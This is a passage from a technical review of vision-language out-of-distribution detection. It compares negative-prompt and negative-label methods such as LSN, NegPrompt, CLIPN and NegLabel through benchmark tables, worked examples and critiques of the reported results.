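| Negative prompts only | 5.16% | 20.48% | 14.58% | 96.73% |
| Both, without the orthogonality penalty | 5.01% | 10.13% | 10.73% | 97.73% |
| Full model | 4.93% | 8.23% | 8.56% | 98.05% |

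Adding negative prompts to the positive ones helps, probably because the two kinds make different mistakes. On iNaturalist, the negative prompts alone do nearly as well as the full model, but on SUN they do worse than the positive prompts alone.

Some of the gain could come simply from combining more prompts. The version with three positive prompts does no better than the version with one, which is partial evidence against this. But the negative prompts are separate for each class and have many more trainable parameters, so a fairer check would combine the shared positive prompt with class-specific positive ones. Nie and colleagues don't report that combination.

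There is also an unexplained difference between the two tables in the FPR95 of negative prompts alone, which is 21.94% in the first and 14.58% in the second. If the first test used one negative prompt per class and the second used three, the difference would be good evidence that each class benefits from having several.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, LSN is nearly tied with CLIPN:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
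|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp, positive prompts only | 38.63% | 91.61% |
| LSN with CoCoOp | 30.22% | 92.96% |
| CLIPN | 31.10% | 93.10% |

LSN has the better FPR95 and CLIPN has the better AUROC, but both differences are much smaller than the variation between CLIPN's own training runs. LSN uses 64 labelled images for each of the 1,000 classes, whereas CLIPN needs only the class names once its "no" encoder is trained.

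LSN cuts MCM's FPR95 by about three quarters with 10, 20 or 100 known classes, but by less than a third with 1,000. One possible reason is that a score based on the least-matching negation is sensitive to noise. Another possible reason is that Nie and colleagues used 64 images per class in the 1,000-class test instead of 128, to save time. They had found that negative prompts perform poorly with few images and gain more from extra images than positive prompts do.

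LSN takes twice as long as CoOp to train and run. The CoCoOp version, which gave the best results, is slower still because its prompts change with every image, so the system can't encode them once and store them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 21.5 milliseconds per test image for fixed negative prompts and 936.1 milliseconds for image-dependent ones in *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

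### NegPrompt's three losses

*Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegPrompt, which uses shared negative prompts, the kind that failed in LSN's experiment. It learns two, and each class adds its own name to the end of both. NegPrompt first trains a positive prompt with CoOp on 16 images per class. It then freezes that prompt, starts the negative prompts from the same vectors, and trains them with three losses.

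The first loss is meant to push the negative prompts away from images of known classes. For an image $x$, NegPrompt computes a softmax over all M negative prompts (two for each class), which gives probabilities $F_1,\dots,F_M$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log F_m(x)$$

The loss is lowest when every negative prompt gets the same probability, which keeps a known image from matching one negative prompt much better than the others. But the printed formula doesn't push the prompts away from the image as a group, because adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the softmax. With two negative prompts at $\tau=0.01$, similarities of 0.26 and 0.20 give a loss of 3.00, while the loss is 0.69 whether both similarities are 0.26 or both are 0.10.

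NegPrompt's first loss doesn't use the image's label either. It favors prompts that match a dog image equally well whether they negate "dog" or "cat", although the negation of "cat" should match better because only that one is true of the image. LSN does train its prompts so that a dog image matches the negation of "dog" less than the negation of "cat".

The second loss is minus the average cosine similarity between each negative prompt and the positive prompt for the same class. It keeps the negative prompts close to the positive ones, so they can't drift to where they match neither known images nor outliers. CLIPN's text loss instead pushes negative prompts away from the positive ones.

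The third loss is the average cosine similarity between negative prompts of the same class, and it prevents them from becoming duplicates. NegPrompt multiplies the second loss by 0.1 and the third by 0.05. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the full method has an FPR95 of 23.01%. Removing the second loss raises this to 27.06%, and removing the third raises it to 26.53%. Li and colleagues don't report results without the first loss.

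Training in two stages matters much more. In an experiment with images from only 10% of the classes, FPR95 was 25.86% when NegPrompt trained the positive prompt before the negative ones and 90.07% when it trained them together. Joint training also lowered classification accuracy from 72.1% to 62.8%.

For detection, NegPrompt puts the positive and negative prompts into one softmax and uses the highest probability among the positive prompts as the familiarity score. With 1,000 known classes, the softmax covers 3,000 texts.

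NegPrompt's FPR95 of 23.01% is well below CLIPN's 31.10%, and both methods use CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. Comparing NegPrompt with CoOp better measures what the negative prompts add. Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 51.68% for CoOp and claim an improvement of about 28 points. However, their four CoOp results average 38.94%, so the improvement is about 16 points.

### Transfer to new class names

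Because NegPrompt's trained vectors are the same for every class, a user can add a new class by attaching its name to them. Li and colleagues tested this by training on images from the first 100 ImageNet classes and then treating all 1,000 as known at test time. The system had the names of the other 900 classes but no images of them.

| Method | FPR95, images from all classes | FPR95, images from 10% of classes |
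|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 38.94% | 45.28% |
| LoCoOp | 28.66% | 37.09% |
| NegPrompt | 23.01% | 25.86% |

The CoOp figure for all classes is the corrected average. LoCoOp is a version of CoOp that uses background regions of the training images as substitutes for outliers. NegPrompt loses the least from the missing images, with its AUROC falling from 94.81% to 93.76%.

NegPrompt's results seem to contradict LSN's. If class names hardly matter in negative prompts, as LSN suggests, it is odd that NegPrompt can make a negative prompt for a new class just by attaching the class's name. It is also odd that shared negative prompts work in NegPrompt when they failed in LSN.

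The two methods use negative prompts differently, which is part of the answer. In LSN's experiment, the negative prompts had to detect outliers by themselves, and the score depended on one of them matching the image much less than the others. If all the negative prompts have nearly the same vector, that score gives almost no information about whether the image is an outlier. In NegPrompt, the positive prompts identify the class, and the negative prompts only have to compete with them for probability, which they can do without differing between classes.

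The printed losses even favour negative prompts that are nearly the same for every class. The first loss is lowest when all the negative prompts match the image equally. The second falls as each negative prompt gets closer to the positive prompt for its class, and a vector in the middle of the positive prompts would be fairly near all of them.

We can test this idea on the three photographs from the earlier table. Suppose all six negative prompts for "dog", "cat" and "horse" have one generic vector, with a similarity of 0.24 to the dog, 0.24 to the wolf and 0.18 to the brick wall. These values are invented. At $\tau=0.01$, the familiarity scores are:

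| Photograph | Positive prompts only | With six generic negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9996 | 0.985 |
| Wolf | 0.9990 | 0.77 |
| Brick wall | 0.422 | 0.05 |

The generic prompts separate the wolf from the dog without negating "dog". They work because the wolf matches "dog" less strongly than the dog does, a difference barely reflected in the MCM score. If NegPrompt works this way, its prompts transfer easily to new classes, because changing the class name barely changes the negative vector. That would also agree with LSN's finding that class names matter little.

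This explanation is a guess based on the formulas. Li and colleagues instead describe the negative prompts as a boundary around the known classes, and found that, on average, outliers match the negative prompts better than the positive ones. Both explanations fit that result. Removing the class names from NegPrompt's negative prompts would help decide between them, but their paper doesn't report that experiment.

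### Results outside the original tests

In later tests of transfer, NegPrompt did worse than MCM, which requires no training. Zhu and colleagues trained several methods on ImageNet and then applied them to datasets with different known classes, including CIFAR and four fine-grained sets. NegPrompt had an average FPR95 of 54.66% and an AUROC of 82.14%, compared with 45.84% and 84.80% for MCM.

This is a harder test than the one with 10% of ImageNet's classes, because the images also come from different collections. NegPrompt's prompts may have learned what ImageNet photographs generally look like, which would help with new ImageNet classes and could hurt on other collections. But LoCoOp, which has no negative prompts, also did worse than MCM on average, so the problem isn't specific to negation.

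Zhu and colleagues blame overfitting and the loss of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Their method applies a trained scaling and shift to the text vectors CLIP outputs, and penalises large changes to them. The penalty raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 19.08% to 22.79%, but with it the method outperformed MCM on the new collections. The method uses dictionary words as its negative texts, so it isn't a direct fix for NegPrompt.

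Other papers also report much weaker results for both methods on ImageNet itself. Zhu and colleagues list NegPrompt's FPR95 as 37.34%, not 23.01%, although they write that they took such figures from the original papers. *FA* (2025), which proposes a rival prompt-learning method, lists 62.08% for NegPrompt and 51.47% for LSN with one training image per class, both worse than MCM's usual result of about 43%. LSN's figure drops to 39.58% with 16 images per class, which fits the original finding that LSN needs many images.

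Missing training details may explain some of the disagreement about NegPrompt. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports choosing its own learning rate and batch size because the original work didn't state them. Different CLIP weights could also contribute. NegPrompt's published lead over CLIPN is therefore uncertain, and a user with only a few images per class might do better with MCM.

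### Prompts that describe the boundary between classes

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that negative prompts often capture too broad a range of features. A prompt that should match everything except dogs may pick up misleading features or ones that overlap with those of other prompts. Their method, PNPS, instead describes how each class differs from similar known classes.

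PNPS first sorts the known classes into groups, such as large carnivores. It then uses a language model to list the visual features that distinguish each class from the others in its group, for example a tiger from a wolf, bear, leopard and lion. If one of the tiger's features is striped fur, the positive prompt for "tiger" is "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur", and the same feature gives "wolf" the negative prompt "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". With five classes in the group and N features for each, every class gets N positive and 4N negative prompts.

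These negative prompts mean something different from the ones in LSN and NegPrompt. The prompt above is true of wolves and denies a feature of tigers. It still relies on the word "no", which He and colleagues acknowledge CLIP may not represent properly. They therefore train one matrix to transform the text vectors and another to transform the image vectors.

The training losses make a wolf image match "a wolf without tiger features" better than "a tiger without wolf features". They also push apart the prompts for the same pair of classes and separate "a tiger with striped fur" from "a wolf with no striped fur".

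PNPS then divides each image into patches and connects each patch to similar patches and to the prompts that match it best. A graph neural network, which passes information along such connections, updates the patch vectors. PNPS averages or otherwise pools these into one vector per image and trains a classifier on it. The final outlier score is the energy of the classifier's outputs $z_c$:

$$E=-T\log\sum_c e^{z_c/T}$$

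Here $T$ is a temperature. The energy is low when at least one known class has a high output, so a high energy marks an outlier.

The criticism that negative prompts are too broad is plausible, but narrower prompts can miss outliers. Features that separate wolves from tigers don't necessarily separate wolves from unfamiliar animals. A fox has no striped fur either, so it fits that part of the wolf's negative prompt just as well as a wolf does. LSN's orthogonality penalty instead encourages prompts to cover a wider range of features, on the assumption that this will catch more kinds of outlier.

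In the ablations on CIFAR-100, keeping only the negative prompts worked better than keeping only the positive ones, and using both worked best. Changing the language model that wrote the prompts made little difference, so He and colleagues concluded that the later training matters more. That fits LSN's finding that the words in a trained negative prompt matter less than the images used to train it.

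He and colleagues also tested the trained boundary prompts without the graph network, using the MCM score. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, this version did slightly worse than CLIPN's general "no", even though CLIPN uses no images of the known classes. PNPS's advantage over CLIPN therefore comes from the graph network and the image classifier trained on its output.

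## How well do these prompts detect outliers that resemble a known class?

In most tests, CLIPN and learned negative prompts detect near outliers better than MCM does, and in some they also beat methods whose prompts name other things. Their error rates are still high. In the harder tests on small CIFAR images, CLIPN and LSN accept about half to two thirds of the outliers when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images.

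*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) describes near outliers as images that differ from the known set only in what they show. Far outliers also differ in how they look, for example in style or image quality, which gives a detector a second difference to detect.

### CIFAR-10 images as outliers for CIFAR-100

A common near-outlier test takes CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Both are collections of tiny everyday photographs, so the look of an image gives little away. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang and colleagues report these results for the ViT-B/32 encoder:

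| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 77.83% | 80.02% |
| Highest cosine | 85.20% | 57.58% |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | 85.44% | 49.84% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | 88.06% | 47.99% |

CLIPN's better rule beats the highest-cosine rule, which uses no negation, by 2.9 points of AUROC and 9.6 points of FPR95, but it still accepts nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images. Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of 94.68% on the same pair of datasets by giving CLIP the real names of the CIFAR-10 classes, so there is room for improvement.

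He and colleagues later repeated this test with newer methods, including NegLabel, which adds thousands of dictionary words to the softmax as negative labels. The table also shows their results for photographs of house numbers, which are far outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | House numbers AUROC | House numbers FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 83.08% | 78.36% | 89.96% | 64.45% |
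| NegLabel | 77.60% | 72.09% | 93.15% | 22.78% |
| CLIPN | 88.66% | 50.67% | 88.20% | 71.72% |
| NegPrompt | 88.53% | 49.96% | 94.19% | 30.99% |

CLIPN's AUROC is 11 points higher than NegLabel's on the near outliers, but NegLabel's is 5 points higher on the house numbers, where its FPR95 is also much lower. This is probably because NegLabel selects the words least similar to the known class names, which suits house numbers but tends to exclude the words that would describe a near outlier. CLIPN doesn't need such a word, because its prompts only have to negate the known class.

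The size of the gap is uncertain. He et al. say they used the ViT-B/16 encoder throughout, but their figures for the energy score (84.04% and 59.16%) are identical to those Wang et al. measured with ViT-B/32, so they probably copied some of the baselines. CLIPN's figures differ from the published ones and may come from a new run. The methods therefore may not all have used the same CLIP weights. Changing the weights moved the AUROC of the highest-cosine score by about 5 points on ImageNet, so different weights probably don't explain all of an 11-point gap.

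He and colleagues' own method, PNPS, scored between 86.65% and 89.72% on the CIFAR-10 outliers, depending on which language model wrote the prompts. CLIPN scored within that range without using any images of the known classes.

### Outliers from the same collection

Another test splits the classes of one dataset into a known group and an outlier group. Wang et al. and Nie et al. follow the set-up of Esmaeilpour et al. and average their results over five such splits.

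| Method | Results from | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Wang and colleagues | 85.58% | 68.68% | 74.76% | 84.29% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | Wang and colleagues | 90.08% | 53.21% | 82.51% | 65.98% |
| MCM | Nie and colleagues | 90.06% | 51.87% | 82.68% | 79.18% |
| CoCoOp, positive prompts only | Nie and colleagues | 93.82% | 38.16% | 85.03% | 69.38% |
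| LSN with CoCoOp | Nie and colleagues | 95.17% | 27.63% | 86.32% | 51.27% |

CLIPN beats its own softmax baseline by 7.75 points of AUROC on the CIFAR-100 splits. But the untrained MCM baseline reported by Nie and colleagues does as well as CLIPN on the CIFAR-10 splits and has about the same AUROC on the CIFAR-100 splits. Both groups used ViT-B/32. The two baselines probably differ in temperature and CLIP weights, so much of CLIPN's apparent gain may come from a weak baseline. The clearest sign that the "no" encoder helps is CLIPN's better FPR95 on the CIFAR-100 splits, 65.98% against 79.18%.

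For LSN, the comparison with CoCoOp better isolates the effect of the negative prompts, because both rows use the same positive prompts. On the CIFAR-100 splits, adding negative prompts lowers FPR95 by 18 points but raises AUROC by only 1.3, so the benefit is mostly around the lenient thresholds that accept most known-class images. LSN built on CoOp gives a similar FPR95 of 53.28%, down from 72.24%. On splits of TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs, FPR95 falls less, from 66.56% to 56.83% with CoCoOp.

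Nie and colleagues also tested the four non-animal classes of CIFAR-10 against ten animal classes from CIFAR-100. LSN accepted only 5.92% of those outliers as known. Detection is easier here because the outliers are less similar to the known classes and because there are just four known classes.

LSN accepts 51% of outliers on the CIFAR-100 splits and 30% in the standard test with 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most outliers in the ImageNet test are less similar to the known classes, but that test also has larger photographs, a different encoder and many more known classes, so the 21-point difference doesn't measure the effect of similarity alone.

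ZOC, which generates names for each image, raised AUROC over its own baseline by 5 points on the CIFAR-10 splits and 4 points on the CIFAR-100 splits. CLIPN raised it over its own baseline by 4.5 and 7.75 points. These results suggest that negation keeps its gain over the baseline at least as well as generated names do when there are more known classes.

### Why a single denial decides the outcome

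A near outlier usually resembles one known class much more than the others. For example, the wolf in the earlier table has a 99.9% probability for "dog" at $\tau=0.01$. Agreeing-to-differ weights each "no" probability by the ordinary probability of its class, so the result for the wolf depends almost entirely on "no dog". The prompts "no cat" and "no horse" also describe the wolf correctly, but their probabilities have almost no weight.

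This also makes the rule's built-in cutoff hard to reach. Let $p$ be the highest ordinary probability and $q$ the "no" probability for the same class. The most favourable case for rejection is that every other "no" probability equals 1. The outlier class then has a probability of $pq+(1-p)$, and the rule rejects the image only if this exceeds $p$:

$$pq+1-p>p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>2-\frac{1}{p}$$

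Competing-to-win always requires $q$ above 0.5. For agreeing-to-differ, the last column below converts the required $q$ into how much more similar the image must be to the "no" text than to the ordinary text at $\tau=0.01$.

| Highest probability $p$ | $q$ needed by agreeing-to-differ | Lead in similarity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.007 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.011 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.034 |
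| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.069 |

Agreeing-to-differ rejects the wolf (last row) only if "no dog" matches the photograph better than "dog" does by at least 0.069, which is more than twice the difference between the dog's and the wolf's similarity to "dog". Competing-to-win rejects it if "no dog" matches better by any amount. Above $p=2/3$, agreeing-to-differ is always more lenient towards outliers than competing-to-win. Wang and colleagues developed CLIPN because earlier detectors fail on outliers that are close to one known class and far from the rest, but agreeing-to-differ, the better-performing of their two rules, requires the largest lead for "no" prompts when rejecting these outliers.

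The cutoffs affect only users who rely on the built-in decisions. AUROC and FPR95 depend on how the familiarity scores rank the images. The two scores differ by at most $1-p$, so for images with $p$ near 1 they are almost the same, and both are close to $1-q$. Agreeing-to-differ ranks images better overall, but it can hardly improve the ranking of an outlier that looks strongly like one class.

A count by Wang and colleagues suggests that $q$ is often high enough anyway. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, thresholding the highest softmax probability at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 wrongly accepted 666, 410 and 171 outliers. Agreeing-to-differ, with its built-in cutoff, accepted 45. If both detectors used the same images and the same ordinary probabilities, agreeing-to-differ must have rejected at least 126 of the 171 outliers whose $p$ was 0.9 or more. By the formula above,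 each of those rejected outliers would have had a "no" probability above 0.89.

But the error count leaves out wrongly rejected CIFAR-10 images. The softmax baseline fell from 666 errors to 171 only because its threshold was stricter, and some of CLIPN's advantage could also come from a stricter threshold.

CLIPN's training probably does little to make the decisive denial reliable for closely related classes, though this is an inference from the method that no experiment above tests directly. Random batches rarely pair a wolf photograph with a denial about dogs, and the model may learn nothing from those pairs about how the two animals differ. If the caption is "a dog on a beach" and the wolf is standing in snow, the missing beach is enough to make the denial true. At test time the text is only "no dog", so the scenery no longer helps.

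Pairs that the encoder already gets right add almost nothing to the loss, so difficult pairs should have more influence as training goes on, which would partly make up for their rarity. Training on batches that contain captions of closely related things would show how much that rarity matters.

### NegPrompt's ImageNet splits

NegPrompt's developers tested it on four pairs of known and outlier classes, all from ImageNet. They call these tests hard, although in two of them most outliers do not closely resemble the known classes. The figures are FPR95.

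| Known classes | Outliers | MCM | Highest cosine | CLIPN | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 dog classes | 166 non-animal classes | 9.17% | 0.49% | 2.07% | 0.62% |
| 30 hunting-dog classes | 55 classes of other four-legged animals | 56.40% | 8.69% | 10.55% | 7.60% |
| 151 common classes | 164 other common classes | 33.05% | 34.34% | 36.85% | 22.89% |
| First 100 classes | Remaining 900 classes | 4.73% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 1.60% |
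| Average | | 25.83% | 11.55% | 13.53% | 8.18% |

NegPrompt has the best average, but the highest cosine comes second, ahead of CLIPN. This is surprising, since the highest cosine does much worse than MCM on the standard ImageNet test when both use OpenAI's weights.

The hunting dogs help explain this. When all the known classes are dogs, a real hound matches many of the names well, so its best match is only slightly above its average. Suppose a hound's highest similarity is 0.30 and its average is 0.27, while a bear's are 0.22 and 0.20. The softmax in MCM discards the overall level of similarity, which in this case contains most of the information, and leaves only a lead of 0.03 for the hound and 0.02 for the bear. The highest cosine keeps that level, and the difference between 0.30 and 0.22 is much clearer.

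CLIPN's large lead over MCM on the hunting dogs is weak evidence that negation helps, because CLIPN's "no" probability also depends on how strongly the image matches the positive text. The highest cosine similarity uses only that match and does slightly better than CLIPN.

The third pair is better evidence for negative prompts. NegPrompt accepts 22.89% of the outliers there, while CoOp, which provides its positive prompts, accepts 33.89%. None of the other three detectors in the table beats CoOp by more than a point. When NegPrompt was trained on images from only 10% of the classes, its FPR95 rose to 26.92% on this pair and to 19.89% on the hunting dogs.

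The developers note that results are generally better on these splits than on the full ImageNet test because the splits have fewer known classes. The hunting-dog split also leaves out the most difficult outliers, the remaining breeds of hunting dog, and uses other four-legged animals instead.

### OpenOOD's near outliers and ImageNet-X

SSB-hard and NINCO are the OpenOOD benchmark's two collections of near outliers for ImageNet. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues pooled the two and tested CLIPN and other methods on them, treating all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known.

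They also built ImageNet-X, a test in which the outliers are closely related to the known classes. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and divided each group between known classes and outliers. For example, Dalmatians are a known class and Great Pyrenees are outliers. Each side has 500 classes and 25,000 images.

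The table gives AUROC. The far outliers come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a general collection of photographs. The last column uses wildlife camera pictures, where 91 animal classes are known and the outliers are 90 other animal classes and empty scenes.

| Method | Far outliers | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52% | 63.72% | 74.32% | 76.42% |
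| NegLabel | 94.83% | 70.44% | 72.15% | 78.74% |
| CLIPN | 93.76% | 82.51% | 77.08% | 61.60% |
| CoOp | 92.38% | 67.54% | 76.63% | 71.35% |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% | 76.91% | 80.95% | 57.62% |

CLIPN is best on the OpenOOD collections, 12 points ahead of NegLabel and almost 19 ahead of MCM. NegPrompt is best on ImageNet-X. NegLabel leads on the far outliers but falls below MCM on ImageNet-X, much as it did with the CIFAR-10 outliers.

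The gain from negative prompts is also larger for near outliers than for far ones. NegPrompt beats CoOp by 0.35 points on the far outliers, but by 9.4 points on the OpenOOD collections and 4.3 points on ImageNet-X. CoOp already separates most far outliers, so the negative prompts have less to correct.

CLIPN's lead over MCM shrinks from 19 points to less than 3 on ImageNet-X, possibly because the OpenOOD outliers come from different collections than the known images. Noda and colleagues argue that the resulting differences in how the images look can help detectors, and they built ImageNet-X from a single collection to prevent this. CLIPN may be using some of those differences on SSB-hard and NINCO. ImageNet-X also has only half as many known classes, which may explain why MCM does better there even though the outliers are so closely related to the known classes.

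CLIPN's AUROC of 82.51% on the OpenOOD collections needs confirmation because it is identical to the figure that Wang and colleagues published for the CIFAR-100 splits. This may be a coincidence, but a second measurement would settle it. Noda and colleagues also report no FPR95, so their test doesn't show how many near outliers CLIPN would accept at the usual threshold.

When Noda and colleagues added drawings, corrupted photographs and other unusual images to both halves of ImageNet-X, every method did worse. NegPrompt stayed ahead with an AUROC of 75.14%, but CLIPN's lead over MCM fell to about one point (69.81% against 68.83%).

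On the wildlife pictures, the ranking reverses, with CLIPN 15 points below MCM and NegPrompt 14 points below CoOp. Without training, CLIP correctly identifies only 8% to 15% of the known animals in these pictures, so CLIPN can reject known animals for the same reason it can reject a husky that CLIP mistakes for a malamute. On a second specialised test, with satellite pictures of buildings and land use, all the methods scored between 51% and 57%, barely above chance.

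### Wrong labels and the image encoder

Some outliers in these tests may actually belong to a known class, which would make the detectors look worse than they are. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the outliers are mislabelled and look like ordinary known-class images, a perfect detector would accept 95% of these mislabelled images at the usual threshold, so its FPR95 would be $0.95\,\varepsilon$. Its AUROC would be $1-\varepsilon/2$, because it could rank them no better than chance against known-class images.

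With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the obvious overlap is between "pickup truck" and "truck". Trucks make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Even if every truck were a pickup, an otherwise perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 9.5% and an AUROC of 95%. CLIPN's FPR95 is 48%, so this overlap can account for only a small part of its errors.

The splits within one collection have no overlapping class names, but they depend on similar classes being labelled correctly. If an ImageNet photograph labelled "Great Pyrenees" actually shows a known breed, ImageNet-X counts a correct acceptance as an error. Such mislabelling is possible, since Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of ImageNet photographs with conflicting labels. Labelling errors make small differences between methods on ImageNet-X hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the overall difficulty, since MCM also does poorly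 on the cleaner NINCO.

The choice of CLIP model matters much more than negation. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that MCM with a ViT-H encoder has an AUROC of 88.78% and an FPR95 of 49.00% on NINCO. With the smaller ViT-B/16, Ansari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.34% and an FPR95 of 79.33%. This 14-point gain in AUROC is larger than what NegPrompt added to CoOp in either of Noda and colleagues' near-outlier tests, though size may not be the only cause because the two models also have different training data. A larger model isn't enough, since ViT-H still accepts 49% of NINCO images as known classes, compared with 16.15% of iNaturalist images.

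Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors were both generally stronger on far outliers. An ordinary image classifier trained end to end on the known classes could detect near outliers well. When the known classes were textures and the outliers were other textures, a small network trained on texture images clearly outperformed zero-shot CLIP. Since even a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors is weaker on near outliers, the vectors are probably part of the problem, and CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt all leave them unchanged.

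## Does naming other things work better than negating the known classes?

Naming other things works better than negation for some far outliers, especially plants. For near outliers, it depends on which names are listed. In the tests so far, a list of words far from every known class does worse than CLIPN on near outliers because it lacks the names of the known classes' close relatives, such as "wolf". A language model can supply those names, and they help a great deal, but the most detailed test of them doesn't compare them with negated prompts.

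### How NegLabel picks and uses its words

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegLabel, which most later work on negative labels builds on. NegLabel takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, keeps the 10,000 least similar to the known class names, and adds them to the softmax. CLIP needs no extra training. Choosing the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and scoring an image takes about a millisecond longer than usual.

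The selection step, NegMining, compares texts only with other texts. It computes each candidate word's cosine similarity to every known class name and ranks the classes from most to least similar. The word's score is its similarity to the class 5% of the way down this ranking, which is roughly the 50th of 1,000 classes. NegMining keeps the words with the lowest scores. Jiang and colleagues don't use the most similar class because one unusual class name could then distort the choice.

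The familiarity score is the share of the softmax that falls on the known names:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the image's similarity to the $i$-th known name, $\tilde{s}_j$ is its similarity to the $j$-th of M negative labels, and $\tau$ is 0.01.

The table applies this formula to the three photographs from the first section, with "dog", "cat" and "horse" as the known classes. The similarities are invented. The first score uses only the distant words "masonry" and "fern", and the second also uses "wolf".

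| Photograph | Best known name | "masonry" | "fern" | "wolf" | Score, distant words | Score, with "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.9999996 | 0.993 |
| Wolf | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.99995 | 0.018 |
| Brick wall | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

"Masonry" is enough to reject the wall. With the distant words, the wolf scores slightly below the dog, but a different background can reverse this order. A dog in front of a brick wall, with a similarity of 0.24 to "masonry", would score 0.998, which is lower than the wolf. Adding "wolf" to the list separates the two animals clearly.

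Adding up the scores for all the known names has an advantage over negation. If CLIP mistakes a husky for a malamute and both are known classes, the image still counts as familiar, whereas CLIPN's stricter rule can reject it.

Jiang and colleagues test this robustness by replacing the known ImageNet photographs with black-and-white sketches of the same classes. With the sketches, MCM's average FPR95 is 70.13%, while NegLabel's is 27.42%, close to its result on ordinary photographs. They didn't test CLIPN on the sketches.

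Some of the 10,000 extra words will match a known image by accident. NegLabel therefore splits the words into 100 groups, computes a score with each group, and averages the scores. An accidental match affects only one of the 100 scores. Grouping lowers average FPR95 on the standard ImageNet test from 28.19% to 25.40%.

However, grouping could make near outliers harder to detect. If "wolf" were the only word on the list that matched a wolf image well, the image would score 0.018 in one group and almost 1 in the other 99, averaging 0.99. The method works best when an outlier matches many of the words at least moderately well.

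### Why more words help, up to a point

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list with a simplified model. Suppose each negative label either matches an image or doesn't, independently of the others. A label matches a known-class image with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with probability $p_2$. If the detector simply counts matches among M labels, then for large M

$$\text{FPR95}=\Phi\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

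where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p_1$ at 1% and $p_2$ at 1.5%, 1,000 labels give an FPR95 of 52%, and 10,000 labels give 0.3%. A tiny difference in how often each label matches is enough if there are many labels.

Real labels overlap in meaning, so the actual gains are much smaller. Average FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 36.14% with 1,000 labels to 25.40% with 10,000, then rose to 31.67% with 50,000, as NegMining selected words closer to the known classes. Choosing 10,000 words at random instead of using NegMining gave 34.69%.

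The same formula shows why distant words do little to help detect near outliers. If "masonry", "fern" and similar words match wolf images only as often as dog images, then $p_2=p_1$ and FPR95 stays at 95%, however many labels the list contains.

### NegLabel against CLIPN on ImageNet

On the standard test with 1,000 known classes, NegLabel's average FPR95 is 5.7 points lower than CLIPN's:

| Outliers | CLIPN FPR95 | NegLabel FPR95 | CLIPN AUROC | NegLabel AUROC |
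|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 23.94% | 1.91% | 95.27% | 99.49% |
| SUN | 26.17% | 20.53% | 93.93% | 95.49% |
| Places | 33.45% | 35.59% | 92.28% | 91.64% |
| Textures | 40.83% | 43.56% | 90.93% | 90.22% |
| Average | 31.10% | 25.40% | 93.10% | 94.21% |

The values above come from Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, but a comparison in their appendix swaps CLIPN's Places and Textures results. The ablation figures in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* list an AUROC of 92.28% for Places and 90.93% for Textures, which agrees with the main comparison. The mistake is therefore probably in the appendix, and CLIPN leads on both collections. The averages are the same either way.

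iNaturalist accounts for 5.5 of the 5.7 points of NegLabel's lead. Over the other three collections, CLIPN averages 33.5% and NegLabel 33.2%. Those three collections contain mislabelled images, so the small differences there are weak evidence of which method is better.

The iNaturalist collection is cleaner, so its result is more trustworthy, but its outlier images in this test show only plants. Jiang and colleagues point out that many ImageNet classes are animals or food, so words for plants are distant from most known names and also describe the outliers well. A detector that only counts matching negative labels, without using the known names, reaches an AUROC of 98.97% on iNaturalist but 62.04% on Places.

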